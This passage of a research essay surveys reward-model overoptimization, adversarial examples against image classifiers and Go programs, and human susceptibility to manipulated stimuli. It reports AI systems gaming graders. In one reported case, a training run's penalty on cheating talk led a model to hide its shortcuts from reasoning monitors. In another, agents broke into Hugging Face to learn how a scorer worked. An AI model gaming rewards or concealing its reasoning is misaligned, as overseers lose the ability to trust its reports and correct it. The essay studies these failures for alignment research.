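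The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at 4 nats (about best-of-150), the gain would be gone at 16 nats (about best-of-24-million). The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to produce the same gain and the same harm. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be badly wrong for another.

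Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. β fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters grew by a given factor, and in the reinforcement learning runs α hardly changed. If α stays fixed in the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles the highest gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, regardless of their size or training data. If that holds generally, an ordinary accuracy test is a better guide to robustness than the theorems on rare errors would imply.

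A larger language model exploited the proxy about as much as a smaller one. The model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, although Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and that the curves might not hold for models that could. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how a scorer worked are closer to such models.

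### Why the gold score falls

Since independent, bell-shaped noise can't make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy scores longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

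A KL penalty did not fix this. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score the same as without the penalty, so the effect was like stopping training early. This result might depend on the training settings.

Collecting new data during training looks more promising. Suppose engineers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula gives an extra gain of β · d · log k. At the distance where a single reward model would peak, its gain is β · d, so four rounds would make the gain about 2.4 times as large. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the predicted gain would grow without limit. The calculation still supports the proposal by Marklund and colleagues that an AI should keep learning what people want as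 it works.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one and tested it with larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion.

They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, drawn from two prompts, to 300,000. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, trying many values of n and recording the highest average gold score. They also tried gradually reweighting the answers instead of using best-of-n selection.

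If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, their law is that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The formula comes from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold score with standard deviation σ and suits a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws is about σ√(2 log m) above average, which gives a limit of roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)). Limiting KL divergence to K separately caps the gain at σ√(2K), and the lower cap applies.

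To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which ranks them completely. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large M the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

Under this law, further gains require extremely large increases in resources. When data is the constraint, the gain is proportional to √log M, so doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power.

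| Comparisons now | Comparisons needed to double the gain |
|---|---|
| 600 | 130 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| 300,000 | 8 × 10²¹ |

These figures leave out p. If p is 1%, someone with 300,000 comparisons would need about 8 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, still far too many to collect. Over the whole range that Aouad and colleagues tested, a 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only 40%. The KL limit must also grow, since doubling the gain takes four times as many nats.

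The experiments support slow growth more firmly than the fourth power. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n selection, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, against 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. If the gain grew in proportion to log M, doubling it would require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 300,000 to 90 billion. For the two larger proxies, the √log M curve fit significantly better than the log M curve when the labels were clean. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits were looser and the two curves were hard to tell apart. All the fitted curves also include a constant term, so the gain need not double exactly when √log M does.

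The theory's mechanism can't be exactly what happens in the networks, either. In the theory, comparing two answers gives no information about a third, but the proxies scored only new answers to new prompts, so any success they had came from generalizing. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for generalization and present the selection problem as an analogy. They have not tested the law with human preferences or by actually training a language model.

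### Limited data need not cause a decline

In this theory, more optimization never lowers the true ("gold") score on average. Aouad and colleagues' proof uses a proxy that scores each answer at its expected gold value given the comparisons. Any policy chosen using those comparisons therefore has the same average gold score as its average proxy score. Raising the KL limit gives the optimizer more policies to choose from, so the gain can level off but can't fall.

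An ideal proxy gives an average score to an answer it has no information about, so a search won't favor that answer. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse applies the same idea in another setting. Real reward models sometimes give unfamiliar answers very high scores, so a shortage of data alone doesn't explain the falling curves. A reward model that properly accounted for its uncertainty could avoid the fall without having an exact concept of a good answer. Engineers have tried to approximate this by combining several reward models and by penalizing unfamiliar answers.

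### Combining several judges

When one reward model scores an answer too high, others that make different mistakes probably won't, so averaging their scores reduces the error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite experiments in which such ensembles reduced overoptimization, especially when the models already differed before preference training. But reward models often share training data and architecture, so they also share mistakes.

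If J judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. However many judges there are, this number stays below 1/ρ. Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit on how much a search through K answers will overrate its choice. If the errors have light tails and no judge is biased toward the prompt as a whole, the average overestimate is at most √(2v log K), where v is essentially the variance of the averaged error. The table applies this to a search through 1,000 answers, measuring the overestimate in standard deviations of one judge's error.

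| Judges | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Overestimate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Ten independent judges cut the limit by about two-thirds, but with a correlation of 0.5 between judges, even a thousand cut it by less than a third.

Disagreement among judges, which many engineers treat as a warning sign, can't be used to find errors that all the judges share. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by two points. Accurate judges would give the same scores if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to prove that nobody can detect shared errors from the judges' scores alone. Detecting them requires an outside measure of quality.

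A single outside measure isn't enough, because its noise can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. In theory, two measures with independent errors solve this problem. For code, one could be a set of exact tests and the other a separate AI judge. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice, since their errors are unlikely to be independent.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

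To penalize answers with uncertain scores, engineers need to measure the uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should produce a distribution of possible scores, and derives a formula for turning that distribution into one number for training.

*From Curiosity to Caution* estimates uncertainty more simply. Its method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network tends to predict poorly on unusual answers, so the method uses its prediction error to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. The adjusted score is the reward minus a multiple of that error.

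The experiments used grade-school math problems (GSM8K), harder math problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). An answer counted as good only if it was correct, so no gold model was involved. The network that measured unfamiliarity was trained only on answers to grade-school math problems.

| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at its best n | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
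| Reward model, n = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, n = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on grade-school math and about half of it on the reasoning tasks. But ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most ordinary-looking answer (last row) nearly matched the combined method on grade-school math and beat it on the other two sets. So the penalty seems to work largely by overriding the reward model's scores.

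Picking ordinary answers works when the language model's ordinary answers are often right. It would work less well on problems the model usually gets wrong or, as Grace's critics pointed out, on tasks that call for an exceptional answer.

### AI judges

Engineers increasingly replace reward models that produce only a number with language models that write an assessment of an answer before scoring it. These generative reward models can follow written criteria and explain their scores, so they might seem closer to having the intended concept.

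According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, replacing human judges with AI judges changes the source of errors. The training target becomes one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and style preferences, which the model in training can learn to exploit. If engineers update the judge and the model together, the two may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Afrin and Shihab add that language models tend to favor their own answers and those of related models, so a second AI judge may not be an independent check.

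Automatic checks, such as running a program's tests, avoid many of these problems but cover less. For example, a check on the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. One response is to score the reasoning too.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

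During training, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

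If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop would then mostly mean that the model used fewer words about cheating, and anyone who monitored only those words would have thought the training had worked.

The grader may have had a correct concept of a shortcut and recognized every shortcut the model discussed. But the model controlled the evidence, much as the robber controls the camera in the diamond vault. A better concept of cheating wouldn't help a grader that sees only the written reasoning. The effect may be larger for some developers' models than for others, since Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

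### Had the proxies found the concept?

Defenders of exact identification can reply that many of these reward models never had the right concept. In one experiment by Gao and colleagues, proxies trained on 8,000 comparisons had an average test loss of 0.655, which corresponds to giving the correct choice a probability of about 52%. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, or 50%. If optimizing against such a score goes wrong, we learn very little about what would happen with a concept that refers to the right thing.

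The larger proxies are harder to dismiss because they had up to half as many parameters as the gold model, shared its basic architecture and were trained on 90,000 comparisons without label noise. If similar networks readily converge on the same concept of a good answer, these conditions should favor it. Yet β declined smoothly with size, with no point at which a proxy seemed to acquire the concept and the gold score stopped falling.

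But the gold model's scores may not be a natural concept either. On the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer, and few people would agree. A proxy that had learned exactly what makes a good answer would score them the other way around, and the experiment would count that as the proxy's error. Different learners might arrive at the same natural abstraction, but there is no reason to expect them to share one network's quirks.

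The gold score also fails to reveal errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. If both overrate a confident tone, optimization will make the answers more confident and raise both scores while people become less satisfied. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't capture the gap between the labels and what people want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. With human judges, then, true quality could start to fall before the gold score does.

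The tests against correct answers in *From Curiosity to Caution* avoid both problems and still show a decline. However, the paper's reward model was general-purpose and may have learned what people like in a chatbot's answer without learning to tell whether a chain of reasoning is correct.

None of these experiments quite tests Wentworth's proposal to use a concept from a network trained only to predict. A reward model usually starts as such a network, but training on comparisons can make its score depend on any features that fit them, including length and tone. For a closer test, researchers could look inside a network never trained to score anything and find a quantity that tracks whether a program is correct. They could then use that quantity to choose among many thousands of programs, and run the chosen ones to see whether they work.

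## What adversarial examples show about learned concepts

Image classifiers can recognize dogs, and Go programs can beat the best human players. These systems are better test cases than many of those reward models because they have learned their concepts far better. Researchers have searched hard for inputs that these systems misjudge, and they call such an input an adversarial example if the system handles ordinary inputs well.

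### How to attack an image classifier

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of ten kinds of things, including dogs, cats, trucks and ships. Each photo is 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the standard test, the attacker may change each number by at most 8. The changed photo usually looks the same to a person.

An attacker with access to the network can compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each number would increase the network's error. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual procedure:

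1. Make a small random change to the photo.
2. Compute the gradient of the error on the correct label.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the error.
4. If any number is now more than 8 away from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically between 10 and 40 times.

Tiny changes to a photo can have a large effect on a classifier's score because they all change the score in the same direction. Suppose a classifier scores how doglike a photo is by multiplying each of the photo's 3,072 numbers by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. An attacker who lowers the numbers with positive weights by 8 and raises the others by 8 reduces the score by about 246. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 4, so someone who tested this classifier with random noise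 would think it was very robust.

### Why the attacks work

Researchers still disagree about why trained networks have this weakness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute it to non-robust features, which are patterns in photos that help predict the label but that a slight change can disrupt and people can't make sense of. On this account, a network that mistakes an altered dog for a cat is responding to real evidence of cats that people don't use.

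The best-known evidence comes from training a network on labels that look wrong. Researchers alter a photo of a dog very slightly so that an existing network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". They do the same with many other photos and wrong labels. A new network trained only on these photos learns to classify unaltered photos correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) includes this result among six facts that an explanation of adversarial examples should account for.

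Others doubt that non-robust features are as useful or as alien as this suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Some attacks may not use predictive patterns at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

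Gorton and Lewis favor a different explanation, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had raised cautiously. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has activity aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i.

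The reading for one feature includes interference from other features that overlap with it, which normally stays small because few features are active at once. Suppose the direction for "dog" has an overlap of 0.01 with each of 1,000 other features. If ten of these are active at strength 1, they add 0.1 to the dog reading. An attacker who activates all 1,000 at the same strength adds 10, which could be much larger than what an actual dog adds.

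Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks trained to say which of several groups of numbers had the largest total. Because the correct answer was exactly defined, the researchers could tell whether an attack had fooled the network or changed the correct answer. When the network had as many internal dimensions as groups, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When it had fewer dimensions, it still answered over 95% of ordinary cases correctly, but attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions predicted from the overlaps between features.

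The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues made one kind of network compress the ten CIFAR-10 classes into a narrow layer just before its final decision. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of an attack's effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. So overlap between the final classes can't fully explain the attacks, though features may also interfere in earlier layers. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for this weakness, not necessary.

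Gorton and Lewis found that training small networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In a larger image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a tool that splits the network's activity into separate features could reconstruct that activity. The tool worked better on more robust networks, which suggests they had less superposition. In the network's last stage, images from a strong attack activated about 351 features on average, compared with 126 for ordinary images. If superposition is a main cause of vulnerability to attacks, robustness involves a tradeoff, because a network without superposition can represent fewer things.

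These explanations have different implications for whether it is enough to identify a concept exactly. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network's concept of a dog includes patterns that play no part in the human one, and Wentworth could fairly say that nobody had found the right concept. Superposition is harder to reconcile with his view, because an engineer might find the direction that does represent dogs, and searching for the input that scores highest along it could still produce a mix of unrelated features.

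Attacks designed against one network also often work on others. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, this depended on the training data. When the data had no correlations between groups, independently trained networks arranged their features differently, and an attack on one fooled another 5% of the time. When the correlations were strong, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and the rate rose to 98%. Defenders of natural abstractions take agreement between independent learners as a sign that the learners have found something real. These networks did learn real structure in their data, but they also made the same errors.

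### Searching for the most doglike image

Feature visualization searches for the image that most strongly activates one part of a network, without having to stay close to an original photo as an adversarial attack does. This makes it about the closest direct test of whether a learned concept survives optimization. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes starting from random noise, computing how each pixel affects a chosen neuron or class score, and adjusting the image step by step to increase the activation.

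An unconstrained search for an image that strongly activates a neuron produces mostly noise and fine, repetitive patterns that look like no object. If the search runs long enough, some of what the neuron normally detects tends to appear, but the patterns still dominate. They seem closely related to adversarial examples. Part of the cause is probably the way these networks skip or pool pixels, which produces checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

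To get recognizable pictures, researchers add constraints:

- They can penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image at each step, although this also suppresses real edges.
- They can shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which survive these changes build up.
- They can make the search stay close to what a separate model has learned about real images.

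With constraints like these, the pictures contain eyes, fur, balls and other things people can name. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) gets similar results from large modern networks by fixing how much coarse and fine detail the image contains and searching only over where that detail goes.

Constraining the search with a model of real images produces the most realistic pictures, but, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also warns, it is then hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the image model. Blurring and shifting contain no information about dogs, so if a search with only those constraints produces dog fur, the fur must come from the network. This would show that the network has learned something real about dogs, even though its highest-scoring image doesn't look like one.

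A neuron that seems to detect dogs may be responding to something else. *Feature Visualization* first produced an image for one neuron that suggested the tops of dogs' heads. A search for several different images at once showed that their common element was fur texture. The neuron also responded to a photo of a spoon with a similar color and texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

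Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a network's behavior on ordinary photos puts almost no limit on what feature visualization, a search for images that strongly activate a unit, will find. They added units to one layer of an image network and set the thresholds too high for any natural image they had seen to activate the new units. Feature visualization produces much stronger activations than natural images do, so it triggered the new units, which steered the search to a pattern the researchers had chosen. The visualizations of all 512 units in the layer then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy on test photos didn't change.

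This is a working example of the functions in Cross and colleagues' proofs, which agree with the correct function on almost every test but have their maximum elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues built it deliberately, so it isn't evidence that training produces such functions. But they also examined unmodified networks and found that feature visualizations and natural images activate largely different intermediate units. A neuron may therefore reach its highest activation through units that natural images hardly activate.

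The constraints resemble the proposal, from the exchange over faces, to look for plans that are both good and realistic. This works fairly well for images, but people can see when a picture has gone wrong and adjust the constraint until the result looks right. To use the same method for plans, they would have to be able to judge plans equally well.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. A strong player needs a good sense of which groups are safe. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, is far better than any human. It uses a neural network to judge positions and a search to look ahead.

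Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo using only legal moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its output on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights or gradients. It began with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

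The adversary first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. They then trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

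This adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary otherwise plays Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. People have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

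Wentworth could reply that KataGo never had the right concept of a safe group. KataGo's developer similarly suggested that the network may have learned to check whether groups are safe by a local method that fails on large ones. That seems plausible, and an exact concept does exist, because the rules of Go settle which groups are safe. But players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had noticed the problem. If people can't tell a nearly right concept of a safe group from the right one after years of use, they will probably find it harder with "good outcome", which no set of rules defines.

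### Three attempts at a defense

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. This soon made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. The retrained adversary still won by capturing rings, and it beat KataGo in 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

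Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defense after KataGo had practiced much longer, and tested two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They trained a new or improved adversary against each defense.

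| Program | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo without a defense | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo after practice with ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table won by capturing rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a human player would find each about equally easy to handle. KataGo learned to deal with the rings it had practiced against but failed on slightly different ones. One adversary also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo, though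 only when KataGo searched much less.

The defenses did increase the computing power needed for attacks. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. These results are from 2024, and newer Go programs may be harder to beat.

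The vision transformer also failed, so the weakness is probably not specific to one type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely see a large ring under threat, because neither side has learned to create one. Its concept of a safe group then fits the games it plays, but an opponent that plays differently can lead it into positions that the concept doesn't fit.

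### Whether scale helps

The main defense for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which engineers attack each training photo and teach the network to classify the altered version correctly. Ordinary training reduces the average error over photos. Adversarial training instead looks for network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of the error on x + δ ],

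where x is a photo. In other words, it reduces the worst error that an attacker can cause near each photo. With a ten-step attack, each training step costs about nine times as much as usual.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of classifiers this way to see how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of the data. Most of the data came from image generators. Their best network, trained on 500 million images, correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos and 73.7% of attacked ones. The result on attacked photos was about three percentage points above the previous record.

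Scale helps, but slowly. By extrapolation, they estimated that reaching human performance on attacked photos would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for a network like their best one. Performing 10³⁰ operations would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Even with unlimited computing power and perfect training data, their curves level off near 90% accuracy.

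Part of the remaining error comes from attacks that change a photo so much that people misread it too. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked photos that the best network misclassified. By their judgments, 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. With those removed, the network's score rises to 79.5%, and the researchers estimate that people would score about 96.5%. This estimate assumes that people would correctly classify every photo the network got right, but most of the gap between people and the network still seems to be real.

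These figures also cover only the kind of attack the network was trained against. Limiting each color value to a change of at most 8 gives engineers a precise set of inputs to defend. Nobody has a similar description of all the strange plans a powerful AI might consider. The Go defenses failed against attacks only slightly different from the familiar ones.

### Easy questions, many times over

Today's language models are far more capable than any of these systems, but they still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a group counted as correct only if the model answered all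 four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only about 60% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which means that errors cluster on particular questions. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant, including models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers in total on the other three variants. Random errors would do little harm under optimization because a search can't rely on them, but a search could find and use an error that repeats on a specific input.

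This isn't a test of optimization, however, because nobody adjusted the questions to fool the models in the final test. Kelly and colleagues did keep only questions that at least one of several mostly older models had failed, which makes the error rate higher than it would be on typical easy questions. Individual human raters, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' scores on a single try.

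Kelly and colleagues also measured how much extra reasoning helps. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got entire groups of math and algorithmic questions right 97.5% of the time with a lot of reasoning and 55.1% with little. On vision questions, the scores were much closer, at 69.9% and 66.8%. Across the 18 models, about three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. More reasoning can correct a mistake in working out an answer, but it helps much less when a model has misperceived the image.

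### Pixels and plans

An attacker can set every pixel of an image directly, but an AI that plans can only produce outcomes through its actions. Many of the inputs it would misclassify may correspond to nothing it could cause. For example, a noise pattern that a classifier scores as a perfect dog does not correspond to any possible animal. This is a good reason not to treat failure rates for images as failure rates for plans.

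How much protection it gives depends on what the concept takes as input. If the AI applies its concept to camera images, the AI can show the camera the misleading pattern, as in the webcam example. If it applies the concept to outcomes it predicts, the pattern has to be one that, according to its world model, an action would produce. That rules out many patterns, although a search could exploit errors in the model.

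The Go experiments are closer to planning. The adversary could reach a misjudged position only through legal moves, against an opponent that made half the moves and was trying to win. It still found such positions, without using gradients. Requiring outcomes to be reachable therefore doesn't make a flawed concept safe, at least when as many outcomes are reachable as in Go.

Turner would point out that the adversary and KataGo were separate programs with opposite aims, and that KataGo was not looking for ways to fool itself. KataGo does something close to a search against its own concept every time it moves, because it looks ahead for positions that its network rates highly. Looking further ahead made it stronger, even against the adversary. If strong optimization always ruined a flawed concept, searching further should have made KataGo play worse.

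Go has two features that probably explain this. KataGo looks ahead using the exact rules, so a deep enough search reaches the capture, and the network's misjudgment of the ring no longer matters. KataGo also learned from the real results of its practice games. When its search exploited an error in the network's judgment, it tended to lose, and training corrected the error. The remaining flaws were in positions its own play rarely reached. An AI that optimizes for working computer programs could have similar protection, because it can run the programs to check whether they work. An AI that optimizes for good outcomes in general would have to rely on people for corrections, and they could correct it only on outcomes they had seen and judged correctly.

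## Whether human judgment would survive the same search

Most tests of a learned concept compare it with human judgment, so designers might aim for an AI that copies human judgment perfectly. If some picture or argument could fool people, it would fool this AI too, and a strong search would tend to find it.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant think people couldn't trust their own judgment of proposals that a powerful search had picked to appeal to that judgment. Extremal Goodhart would therefore remain a problem even if an AI's value judgments matched a human's perfectly. In Yudkowsky's notation, human judgment would be the AI's target T, which can still differ from V, what people truly value.

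People may care about the whole universe but can look at only a small part of it, as Demski explains in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, and this accounts for part of the difference. An AI that searched for the future that looked best to human inspectors might sacrifice everything they wouldn't see. Alignment researchers call such futures siren worlds. They would be a problem even if the inspectors correctly judged everything they saw, and people also misjudge things they can see.

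### Supernormal stimuli

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose color and dimpled glass resemble a very large female. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. The animal's response works well for the things its ancestors met, but an object outside that range triggers it more strongly.

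Human responses can also be exploited. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, tastes about 600 times as sweet as sugar and provides almost no energy. But people who drink diet soda usually know that it contains no sugar, so the sweetener exploits their sense of taste without giving them a false belief. An AI that copied people's immediate reactions would be much easier to exploit than one that copied their considered judgments.

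### Pictures that change what people see

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered pictures to fool ten image networks at once, then showed them for about 70 milliseconds each to 38 people, who had to choose between two options, such as cat and dog. The alterations changed each color value by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is visible but generally doesn't fool someone with time to look.

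Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check that the alterations weren't just spoiling the pictures, the researchers also added the same alterations upside down, and 22 of the 35 did worse with the alterations the right way up. In another test, people had to answer "cat" or "dog" for a picture of something else, such as an airplane, that the researchers had altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. People chose the networks' answer more often than chance.

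*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. The researchers showed people two versions of one photo, such as a photo of an omelet, and asked which looked more like a cat. When no color value had changed by more than 2, people chose the version that the alteration favored 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that hadn't been used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. People also made few mistakes when identifying what a single altered picture showed, even with larger alterations.

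The agreement between people and networks on adversarial images is real but small, and some earlier reports probably overstated it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement on several kinds of adversarial images fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and the answer options. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as color.

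Image alterations designed with better models of human vision had much larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared alterations designed with ordinary networks and with adversarially trained ones. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animals. The ordinary networks' alterations hardly affected their answers. With the best adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. Alterations could also steer people toward a particular wrong animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

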